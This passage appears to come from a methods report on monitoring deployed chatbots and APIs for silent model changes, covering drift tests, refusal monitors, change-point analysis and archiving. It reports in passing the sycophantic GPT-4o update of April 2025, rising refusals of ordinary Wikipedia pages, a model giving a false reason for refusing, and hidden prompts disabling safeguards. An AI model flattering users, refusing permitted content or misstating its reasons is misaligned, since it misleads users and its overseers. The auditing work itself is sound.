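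*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need them. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, on which two candidates for the first token are practically tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt always gives the same first token, but on a border input, rounding on the server can lead to either one. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model always gives the same first token.

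To find border inputs, the software sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check 75% of the time, because all three answers match the other 25% of the time. The software then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs and later sends each input three more times.

An unbroken tie will also give three matching answers 25% of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. The researchers therefore averaged a distance across the five prompts, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. A two-way tie that collapses to one token gives 0.5. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

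On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that reads only text reached 0.88 for $67. It found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The method detected this change from outside, though replacing an entire model is about the easiest kind of change to detect.

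### Comparing whole answers

Other tests need only ordinary text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an API and the same number from a reference, such as the original weights or the same API at an earlier date. They line up pairs of answers and count the positions where the characters or tokens match. The test result is

average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

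If answers match in 30 places within each group but in only 20 places across the groups, the result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 20) = 20. The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same system. A permutation test shows whether it is larger than chance would produce.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

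In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found two weaknesses in the test. The distance between two copies of the same model can be large because providers run them with different software, so the test may flag a provider that has changed nothing important. The test also caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model and scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words were. The API's answer is then ranked among the 100. If both systems are the same, its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly, and if they bunch together,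 the systems differ.

The rank test was good at detecting hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, but it rarely detected weights compressed to 8 bits. It also avoided an error that the character-matching test made when one provider left out the space at the start of every answer. The missing space shifted all the characters by one place, so the character-matching test reported a difference every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, it reported a difference 21% of the time.

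Honest providers also choose different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated both tests to tolerate these choices. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. *API-TAIL*'s own method first adjusts for an overall shift in how unlikely the answers are under the claimed model, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. In one setting, it raised the alarm when more than 7 of 200 answers were this unlikely. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in no more than 7% of audits of any ordinary honest endpoint.

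This matters to a product tester because a staged rollout or a routing fault also changes only some of the answers. But both the rank test and API-TAIL require the model's weights, so the invented team could use them on its open-weight control but not on a commercial assistant.

### Checking every week without extra false alarms

If the invented team runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate in each of 12 waves, and the results are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). A monitor that checks every few hours would almost certainly raise one soon.

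**E-values** solve this problem. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet that the system has changed, with odds set so that the monitor at best breaks even on average if it hasn't. The monitor puts each payout into the next bet. If the system hasn't changed, the monitor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however many times it checks, so reaching $20 can serve as the alarm.

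One standard formula turns a p-value into the payout 1 / (2√p). P-values of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01 give payouts of 1, 5 and 5. Their product is 25, so the alarm goes off at the third check.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses e-values. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. The monitor measures how far apart two fingerprints are, runs a permutation test and adds the result to the evidence so far. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

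In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a change of model family, version or serving software, or a switch to compressed weights, at the next check. A small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. Each change set off exactly one alarm.

The 1-in-20 guarantee holds only if each bet is fair given the results so far, but Leshin and colleagues compare every new fingerprint with the same baseline. If that baseline is unusual, every later comparison will be more likely to trigger an alarm, and the paper doesn't explain how the system allows for this. The invented team could check by running the procedure on its local open-weight control, which should set off almost no alarms.

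### What still works in a chat app

| Method | What it needs | Use in a chat app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | No |
| Border inputs | Temperature at or near zero | No |
| Rank test and API-TAIL | The model's weights | Not for closed models |
| Model Equality Testing | Several answers per prompt and a reference | Yes |
| Fingerprints with e-values | 800 short answers per check | Yes, slowly |

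One 800-request fingerprint from an app would take 16 hours at the Stanford audit's pace of 150 prompts every three hours. The invented team already saves 400 app answers a week, so it can avoid these extra requests by using Model Equality Testing to compare each wave's text with the previous wave's. It should leave out questions about current events and strip the formatting so that a new heading style isn't mistaken for a new model.

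The team then has to find out how sensitive the comparison is with only five answers per item. It can store API answers from before and after an announced update to chat-latest and check whether its method detects the change. It should also run the method on two weeks of answers from a fixed snapshot, where it should find no change.

Another option is to ask for something random. Tian had models flip a coin, choose a digit, choose a whole number and write ten random digits, three times each. Models strongly favor certain answers to these requests, and the 12 short answers revealed every substitute model. They might not reveal a minor update to the same model, which the study didn't test.

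Both approaches require fresh chats, because earlier conversation changes the fingerprint. When asked for a random digit, the open model Gemma chose 3 in 94% of fresh chats, but after a long conversation it chose 7 in 77% of cases. Tian tested nine models in long conversations against a reference from fresh chats, and Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged each of them in 55% to 100% of attempts. The invented team should therefore compare any account that has a history only with accounts that have the same history.

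Tian also recommends collecting the reference at the same time as the answers under test. In one run, the reference was collected two to four days after the answers, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 unchanged sessions. With a 5% false-alarm rate, three or more false flags would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence for a strict time limit is weak. A tester looking for updates has to compare answers from different dates anyway.

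### When a detected change matters

An alarm means the outputs differ, but the difference may be trivial. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up words. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it doesn't show whether users got worse answers.

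Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with scores on a coding test. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between pairs of systems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs differed greatly in wording but were almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. After an alarm, a team should therefore run an extra wave of its own items to check whether the behaviour it cares about has changed.

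Changes that matter can also escape these methods. Two incidents that providers later explained are useful for judging them.

The first is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI says it began releasing the new version in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

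A team that tested only on Wednesdays would have missed the whole episode. So would a team that tested only a dated API snapshot, because the update was to ChatGPT. A daily text comparison in the app might have detected a change by the weekend, but the result would have looked like the one for Parasail's new hardware. Only questions that invite flattery would have shown what was wrong. In the release note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving and a more proactive style, and none of the tests it used to approve the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the new version on a small group of users first, so a few accounts had it before the announced date.

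The second is Anthropic's account of three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, with no change to the model's name. One of them, a routing error, affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. The error became more common after Anthropic changed how it spread the load across its servers on 29 August, and it peaked at 16% of requests two days later. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the faults went undetected for weeks.

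The invented team's test would probably have missed the routing error too. Suppose the error cut an affected answer's chance of passing from 90% to 60%. Even if the team had collected all 400 API answers in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the average would have fallen by only 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points, less than the 7.4 points the test can reliably detect. At the original rate of 0.8%, it would have fallen by about a quarter of a point. Border inputs would have done no better under the rule from the 23-day study, because a fault in 16% of requests can raise the true distance by at most 0.16, far below the threshold of 0.5.

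Rare faults are easier to find by checking for their symptoms than by tracking an average. Another of the three faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A script that counts answers containing characters from unexpected writing systems could detect this after one or two cases. The team can run similar checks for empty replies, repeated sentences and answers that stop halfway.

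Text-only questions in fresh chats would also have missed two of the 2026 faults: the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna and the idle-session bug in Claude Code. If users send images or return to old conversations, some test items should cover those uses.

### What to record with every answer

A version log stores the circumstances of each answer alongside the answer's text. The collection software can save most of these details automatically.

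| Record | In the chat app | Through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | When the prompt went out and the answer finished, in UTC | The same |
| Version | The menu label and any label beside the answer | The name requested, the name returned and the alias's current target |
| Access | Account, plan, country, and app or browser version | Company hosting the model, region and account |
| Settings | Memory, custom instructions, search and reasoning choice | Temperature, reasoning effort, tools, length limit and system prompt |
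| Session | Turn number, time since the last message and account history | Every earlier message in the request |
| Raw result | The full page, including notices about limits or fallbacks | The full response, including its ID, errors and retries |
| Collection | Version of the team's software | The same |

Testers should log the hosting company because the same model name can lead to different systems. A reseller can also forge the data returned with an answer, as Tian notes, so the version name is most trustworthy when it comes directly from the company that made the model. If the app showed no version label, testers should record that and not fill in a guess later.

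Once per wave, the team should also save the provider's release notes, published system prompts, model list and retirement notices, since companies edit these pages. A model's retirement notice can appear while a study of it is under way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes a notice dated 8 May 2026 for gpt-5.3-chat-latest, the API counterpart of GPT-5.3 Instant, and the Stanford team was still collecting answers that month.

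Suppose that in week 3 of the invented weekly test, the app's menu label stays the same, but the style of the answers changes on Tuesday for accounts 2 and 4 and on Thursday for the other three. If the team recorded the account and time with each answer, it can separate the answers from before and after each account's change instead of averaging two versions into one score for the week.

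## Detecting a change over months and finding its cause

A team needs scores from many dates, and a way of comparing them, to tell whether refusals rose after an app switched models and whether the switch was the cause. A version log can show only that the switch happened and when. One widely reported comparison from 2023 went wrong mainly because of its scoring.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

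In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of each of two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The result seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4.

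But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. This time the June version did better, because it called almost all of them composite, while the March version called almost all of them prime. The critique concluded that GPT-4's usual guess had changed, which is a change in behaviour, and that neither version had been checking for factors.

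In the final version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. This drop may not reflect a large loss of ability. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. A model could get close to that by checking the last digit and guessing "prime" unless it was even or a 5, because about two-thirds of the composites in the range they used end in one of those digits. The critics had left these easy numbers out.

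The June version also stopped showing its work. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the earlier version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction to think step by step.

On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's solutions that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) still cites the fall to 10% as evidence of drift "without any version change", although Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates.

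Formatting can also make a model seem to improve. In a question-answering program that required replies in a set form, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the program could not read correct answers from the March version. In another test, however, the share of replies that followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer.

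A team should therefore score each answer twice, once exactly as it arrived and once with the formatting removed. A company that feeds the model's code straight into other software needs the first score, because the extra marks would break its product. Someone who wants to know whether the model has become worse at programming needs the second.

An average can also hide how much has changed. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, defines drift as the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions. It compares only the type of outcome, such as answering or declining, so it would not count a right answer replaced by a wrong one.

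That share needs a baseline too, because an unchanged model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June. Kaplan calls these repeat runs the closest thing to a null test in earlier published work on drift, and notes that none of the earlier studies stated the smallest change it could measure.

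### Refusals about Israel and abortion

A monitor that runs for months can show when behaviour changed, while two snapshots can show only that it did. AI Watchman, a refusal monitor built by Dai and colleagues, tests five systems on 3,121 Wikipedia texts in 52 categories. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the texts, DeepSeek refused 2.7% in Chinese and 2.5% in English, and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The fifth system, OpenAI's separate moderation filter, flagged 2.4%.

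Two increases in refusals stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza were in the news. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and the newly refused pages included "Medical abortion". That week, the Texas legislature was passing a bill to let people sue distributors of abortion medication. GPT-4.1's abortion refusals reached 30% about a week later.

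These percentages come from very few pages. The abortion category has ten, so GPT-5's increase there is two pages, each attempted once. If the Israel topic also has ten, its increase is four pages. Even if no page changed the other way, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The number of comparisons makes this worse. Testing 52 categories on 5 systems means 260 tests per wave. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 of them would show a change even if nothing had changed. Fortnightly waves would produce about 340 false alarms a year, and a reader looking for a matching news story could probably find one for many of them.

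There are three common remedies:

- **Divide the threshold by the number of tests.** Each test then needs a p-value below 0.05 / 260, or about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a wave below 5%, but it misses many real changes.
- **Limit the share of false alarms.** The team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / 260. It reports that result and all those ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported changes should be false.
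- **Test again with new answers.** If the team retests the 13 categories and applies the same 5% threshold, fewer than one false alarm should remain on average.

Dai and colleagues took the third approach with their 100-run checks of GPT-4.1's abortion refusals. The most useful check was for "Anti-abortion movements", a page GPT-4.1 had never refused in the regular rounds but refused in 75% of these runs. If that rate had applied all along, even three rounds without a refusal would happen only 1.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 became more likely to refuse, but the evidence for the increases for Israel and for GPT-5 still comes from single attempts.

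A confirmed increase in refusals wouldn't prove that OpenAI changed its policy on abortion. New weights or a general safety update could have the same effect. So could a rule about medical instructions, since GPT-5's refusals mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages". A team could test for such a rule by including equally detailed pages on other medical topics, such as insulin. It shouldn't rely on the stated reasons alone, because GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated more than 380 longer pages. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause.

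Their counts also depend on a list of refusal phrases. They had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. If a model began refusing in phrases that weren't on the list, its measured refusal rate would fall.

### Sudden shifts during the 2024 US election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The models gave over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The study cost about $45,000, including $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. The researchers used APIs because chat apps had strict usage limits and would have required new accounts every day to keep earlier conversations from affecting later answers.

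The study used three kinds of questions to help separate causes. Some had answers that the campaign shouldn't affect, such as the date of the election. Others had answers that could change with events, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy. The rest came from maths, medical and general-knowledge tests and had nothing to do with the election. Eight of the 12 models had no web access, so the day's news couldn't directly change their answers.

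Cen and colleagues compared answers by meaning, much as Stability Monitor does. They measured how far each answer was from the average of that model's answers to the same question over the whole period. For models without web access, this distance shifted suddenly on three dates and stayed at its new level each time.

The 2 October shift appeared only in GPT-4o, whose alias moved from its May snapshot to its August one at that time. The researchers have no explanation for the 24 September shift. The 3 September shift appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini. Model updates are an unlikely cause, because two companies would have had to update several models on the same day, and the study used a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not supposed to change. The study's Perplexity model also changed on 3 September, so someone may have edited the collection software that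 day. That would explain the timing, but not why Gemini stayed the same.

A version of GPT-4o that could search the web showed another shift in mid-October, probably because of how the researchers collected its replies. They had limited the length of replies to save money, and more replies began to stop before reaching an answer.

Measuring distance from the average of the whole period can also hide a change. If a model's answers change halfway through, the average lies midway between the old and new answers, so both are equally far from it and the shift doesn't show in the plot. Using the first few weeks as the baseline avoids this.

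The shifts were also often slight. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its answer to one question by explaining that it wasn't possible to predict vote percentages. Afterwards, it typically began with an apology and said that it couldn't predict them. A difference like this can be statistically clear across hundreds of questions without mattering much to a voter.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about the opposite mistake, in which an automated comparison misses a difference that people notice. The study uses "drift" to mean the distance between a chatbot's answer and an expert's, not change over time. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 people each put 62 questions to ten chatbots and rated how faithfully the answers matched the expert ones. On a scale where 0% is a perfect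 match, Claude scored 47%, Gemini 49% and the other eight between 78% and 81%.

Claude and ChatGPT differed by about 33 points in these ratings, but by only 1.2 points on automated measures of text similarity. The raters compared each answer with a single reference, so they may have marked down good answers that took a different approach. Still, if a monitor tracks only text similarity, people should read some of the answers from before and after each shift.

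### Asking the same factual questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They read the answers themselves and scored them for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation around the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

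Full Fact tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots tested for accuracy") from TRT Haber. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Answers that alternate like this look more like ordinary variation between repeats than the effect of a series of updates. Repeating the question several times on the same day would help to show which it was.

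Other mistakes need a closer look at the reasoning. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. A score of "wrong" would not have distinguished this mistake from an outdated or invented figure.

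### Finding the break

In the invented example, the team records how often the assistant refuses the 80 test items. Over 12 weeks, the app's refusal rates are 11, 9, 10, 10, 9, 11, 17, 19, 18, 18, 19 and 17%. The team first plots each week's difference from a baseline, with a 95% interval. With the variances assumed earlier, the interval for the difference between two single weeks is about ±5 percentage points. One week at 14% would therefore be weak evidence of a change, but six weeks near 18% are much stronger evidence.

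The shape of the plot gives the first clue to the cause. A lasting jump suggests an update, while a gradual rise could come from a staged rollout or an account's growing history. A brief spike more likely comes from an outage or a temporary fault.

To find the date of a jump, the team tries every possible break. For each one, it subtracts the average before the break from the average after it and divides the difference by its standard error. The largest result marks the most likely date, which here is between weeks 6 and 7. Trying many dates makes it more likely that a large result will appear by chance, so the team runs a permutation test, shuffling the weeks repeatedly and rerunning the whole search each time.

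In this series, the six highest weeks all come last, which would happen in one in 924 random arrangements. Shuffling assumes that neighbouring weeks are no more alike than distant ones. A slow rise would break that assumption and could be mistaken for a jump, so the team should also check the plot.

The team then uses the same break date for every other system it tested. If it chose the most striking date for each system, it would be comparing different periods.

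### Dividing up the increase

The team's API requests use an alias, and its pinned control is a dated snapshot. All three systems answered the same items at the same times.

| System | Weeks 1–6 (%) | Weeks 7–12 (%) | Increase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat app | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| API alias | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| API snapshot | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The snapshot's refusals rose by 1 point, so the team treats 1 point as shared by all three systems. The alias's refusals rose by 2 points more than the snapshot's, and the app's by 5 points more than the alias's. These add up to the app's total rise of 8 points (1 + 2 + 5).

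Each of these numbers is uncertain. Every item has 30 answers in each period (5 repeats × 6 weeks). The 5-point part compares four sets of answers, from the app and the alias before and after the break. For a refusal rate p, the chance variation is about p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.11, or 0.44 in total. If the true difference also varies between items with a variance of 0.02, as assumed earlier, the standard error is

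√((0.02 + 0.44 / 30) / 80) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The same method gives the other two intervals.

| Part of the app's increase | Points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared with the snapshot | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 |
| Added with the alias | 2 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| Only in the app | 5 | 0.9 to 9.1 |

The team can be fairly confident that something happened in the app that did not happen through the API, but not that the alias changed more than the snapshot, or that the snapshot changed at all. The intervals would be wider if results from the same week shifted together, for instance because the servers were busy. The team could check for this by looking at the spread of the weekly averages.

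The division also depends on several assumptions. The first is that whatever affected the snapshot added the same number of points to the other two systems. This is easier to accept when all three start at 10%. If the app had started at 20%, a cause that raised each system's refusal rate by a tenth of its starting value would have added 2 points to the app and 1 to the snapshot.

The second assumption is that the app received the same model update as the alias. OpenAI's descriptions of chat-latest stopped mentioning free users during 2026, so a free app might not have received the update. In that case, the alias's 2 points could not help explain the app's change, and all 7 of the app's points beyond the shared one would need another explanation.

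The third assumption is that the causes don't affect each other. A new model might refuse slightly more alone but much more when combined with the app's instructions. The 5 points would then appear only in the app, even though the model update was partly responsible. The calculation shows where refusals rose, but the team still has to find out why.

### Checking rival causes

Different causes should affect different systems, which narrows the search.

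| Possible cause | Where the change should appear | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | App and alias, not the snapshot | Test the old and new snapshots side by side |
| New instructions | App only | Compare saved copies of the system prompt |
| Changed search results | Surfaces that search the web | Repeat the items with search off |
| Changed facts | Items about the facts concerned | Score against a dated answer key |
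| Changed judge | Every system, including the controls | Rescore old answers |
| Changed accounts | Some accounts only | Compare accounts, then try new ones |
| Changed procedure | Every system that uses the procedure | Run the old and new procedures together |

For the invented team, a **new model** could explain the alias's extra 2 points. If the provider offers both snapshots, the team can run its items on both on the same day with the same judge. If the new snapshot doesn't refuse more often, a new model probably doesn't explain the API result. The provider's documents may not settle the question. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what companies disclose about changes, warns that the system described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one it serves.

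New instructions could well explain the 5 points found only in the app. An edit to the published system prompt between weeks 6 and 7 would support this, especially if the new text concerned the kind of question the app began refusing. Adding the text to API requests is a weaker test, because this often failed to reproduce an app's scores in the Stanford study.

If the 5-point difference disappears when search is off, changed search results become a more likely cause. The team should compare the pages cited before and after the break. Testers can also affect search results by publishing their findings. A chatbot that searches might find a published fact check and correct its answer without being updated. It therefore helps that Full Fact, in another analysis, separately listed mistakes it had identified before publishing its articles.

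**Changed facts** can make a right answer wrong. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as UK prime minister in July 2026, but TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek was still naming Starmer on 15 September. An answer key that hadn't been updated would show DeepSeek's accuracy as steady and a decline for chatbots that had switched to Burnham.

However, a change limited to questions about current events doesn't prove that events caused it. In Cen and colleagues' data, the 24 September shift in Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared only in its answers to those questions, even when the model had no web access.

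A **changed judge** could explain the shared 1 point, in which case the locally run open-weight model should also appear to refuse more often.

**Changes to some accounts** could produce the app's whole increase. If three of the team's five accounts stayed at 10% and the other two rose to 30%, the average would be 18%. The team would then check those two accounts for an experiment, a plan change or stored memory.

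When real users supply the conversations, the users may change as well as the assistant. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1, during which the chatbot increasingly set limits and referred people elsewhere. The researchers found no detectable change in the mix of users' states, and the shift in the chatbot's responses remained when they recalculated the later weeks' response rates using the week 1 mix. A change in users' distress is therefore an unlikely cause, but the analysis doesn't separate an update to GPT-4.1 from the effect of people coming back each week. Including new users every week would help separate the two.

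A **changed procedure** can be as small as a different order of questions. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same items twice a day. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. One more day of news could hardly affect judgments of actions taken months or years earlier. The most likely reason is that the order of the items changed each day but was the same for both runs on a given day. With only the first run of each day to compare, this would have looked like rapid drift. Scores of presidential actions did move further apart over 25 days, but by less than the chatbots differed from one another on the same day.

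Several causes can also act together, and if a provider changes something almost every week, a shift in scores that coincides with one change is weak evidence that the change caused it. The evidence is stronger if the scores shift back when the provider reverses the change. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, a team with daily scores could have checked whether flattery fell again as the old version returned. The hypothetical team should keep testing after week 12 if the provider announces that it has reversed a change.

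## Making the test repeatable after the product has changed

Suppose a year after the invented test, a critic doubts that the app's refusals rose from 10% to 18%. The provider has since retired the model and redesigned the app. The critic could rescore the saved answers, rerun the questions on the old version if anyone still serves it, or run them on the current app. People call all three "reproducing" a result, but each checks something different.

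### Three meanings of reproduction

Re-scoring means applying the scoring rules to the stored answers again. It doesn't require access to the assistant, so it still works after the model is retired. If the new scores agree with the old ones, the published result follows from the answers. Agreement can't show that the team collected the answers properly, though. If a script cut off long replies, the archive would contain the cut-off versions, and re-scoring them would give the same scores as before.

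If the scores differ, the likely causes are a bug, an unclear rule or a change in the judge. Small differences are normal when the judge is a model. Kaplan's judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 1.5% of stored answers, and at that rate about 216 of the hypothetical team's 14,400 verdicts would change.

Re-scoring saved answers can also reverse a conclusion. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 snapshots seemed to show a collapse in programming performance, but showed an improvement once Chen and colleagues removed the extra formatting. They could not have discovered this if they had kept only the pass and fail marks. Re-scoring might also help explain why Wang and colleagues found slightly less flattery from GPT-5.3 Instant in the app than through the API, while Klem and Peters found much more. Each team could run its scoring program on the other's saved answers, even after OpenAI retires the model.

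A same-version rerun sends the original prompts to the original version. This works with an API snapshot until the provider retires it, and with an open-weight model for as long as someone keeps the weights. It may be impossible with a chat app even a week later, since outsiders can't restore the old system prompt, filters or search results.

If a same-version rerun agrees, the first result was probably not an accident of sampling. Before reading anything into a disagreement, the team has to know how far two runs of an unchanged system usually differ. With 80 items, five repeats and the variance assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference is

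√(2 × 0.09 / 5 / 80) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

Two runs should therefore differ by no more than about 4 points 95% of the time. A larger difference suggests a fault in one of the runs or a change on the provider's servers.

A current-product rerun sends the prompts to the product as it is today. If the result is the same, the finding still applies to today's users, which is often what readers want to know. A different result doesn't refute the original finding, because the product may have changed. For example, a 10% refusal rate in the current app is very weak evidence about whether the rate was 18% last year.

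### What to archive

The version log records the circumstances of each answer. The archive has to contain everything else a stranger would need to get from the prompts to the published score.

| Keep | Why a later tester needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact prompts, in the order sent | A reworded or reordered item may get a different answer |
| Raw answers, before any clean-up | The extraction code may have a bug |
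| Page captures and screenshots | The capture preserves text and links, and the screenshot shows what a user would have seen |
| Account state, including settings, visible memories and scripted history | To build a matching account |
| Times, region and subscription tier | To match answers to a rollout that comes to light later |
| Copies of the pages the assistant cited | To tell a wrong source from a source the assistant misread |
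| The answer key for each wave | The right answers to news questions change |
| Scoring code and the software versions it ran on | To repeat the calculation exactly |
| The judge's version, instructions and verdicts | To tell a changed judge from a changed result |
| The test plan and every amendment | To see which analyses the team chose in advance |

Companies retire judge models too. A team can archive the weights of an open-weight judge. If the judge is hosted, the team should archive its human-labelled anchors so that later testers can check a replacement judge against them.

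The team can also let critics check that nobody has edited the archive. After each wave, it runs the files through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and posts the code publicly. Changing one letter of one answer would change the code, so a critic can later run the same function on the files and compare the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, says the documentation should let another auditor repeat the method and verify the results. The invented team could try this after wave 1, when it can still fix a missing file, by giving the archive to someone outside the project and asking them to reproduce that week's score.

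### Publishing the items or keeping them private

Publishing a test's questions lets other people find flaws in them, as critics did with the prime-number test in the 2023 GPT-4 study. Dai and colleagues publish AI Watchman's full set of texts, its code and interactive charts of the results, so anyone can check a refusal or extend the series.

A provider may train on published test items, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. It could also treat them differently without training on them, for example by exempting AI Watchman's Wikipedia pages from a filter. The test would then record fewer refusals while users saw no change. Testers can look for this by adding new wordings and new pages on the same topics.

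Private items only partly avoid the first danger, because the provider receives every prompt. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's prompts and answers without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, such as a distinctive made-up string, to the test files. If a later model can reproduce the string, it probably trained on the files. The canary won't reveal training on the provider's own logs unless the string is also in the prompts, but including it there would mark them as a test.

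Private questions also require readers to trust the team. To help with this, the team can also post a hash of its question file before the first wave and release the file when it no longer needs the questions, so that readers can check that they are the original ones. Some questions should stay private even then. Brundage and colleagues point out that in fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may themselves be dangerous.

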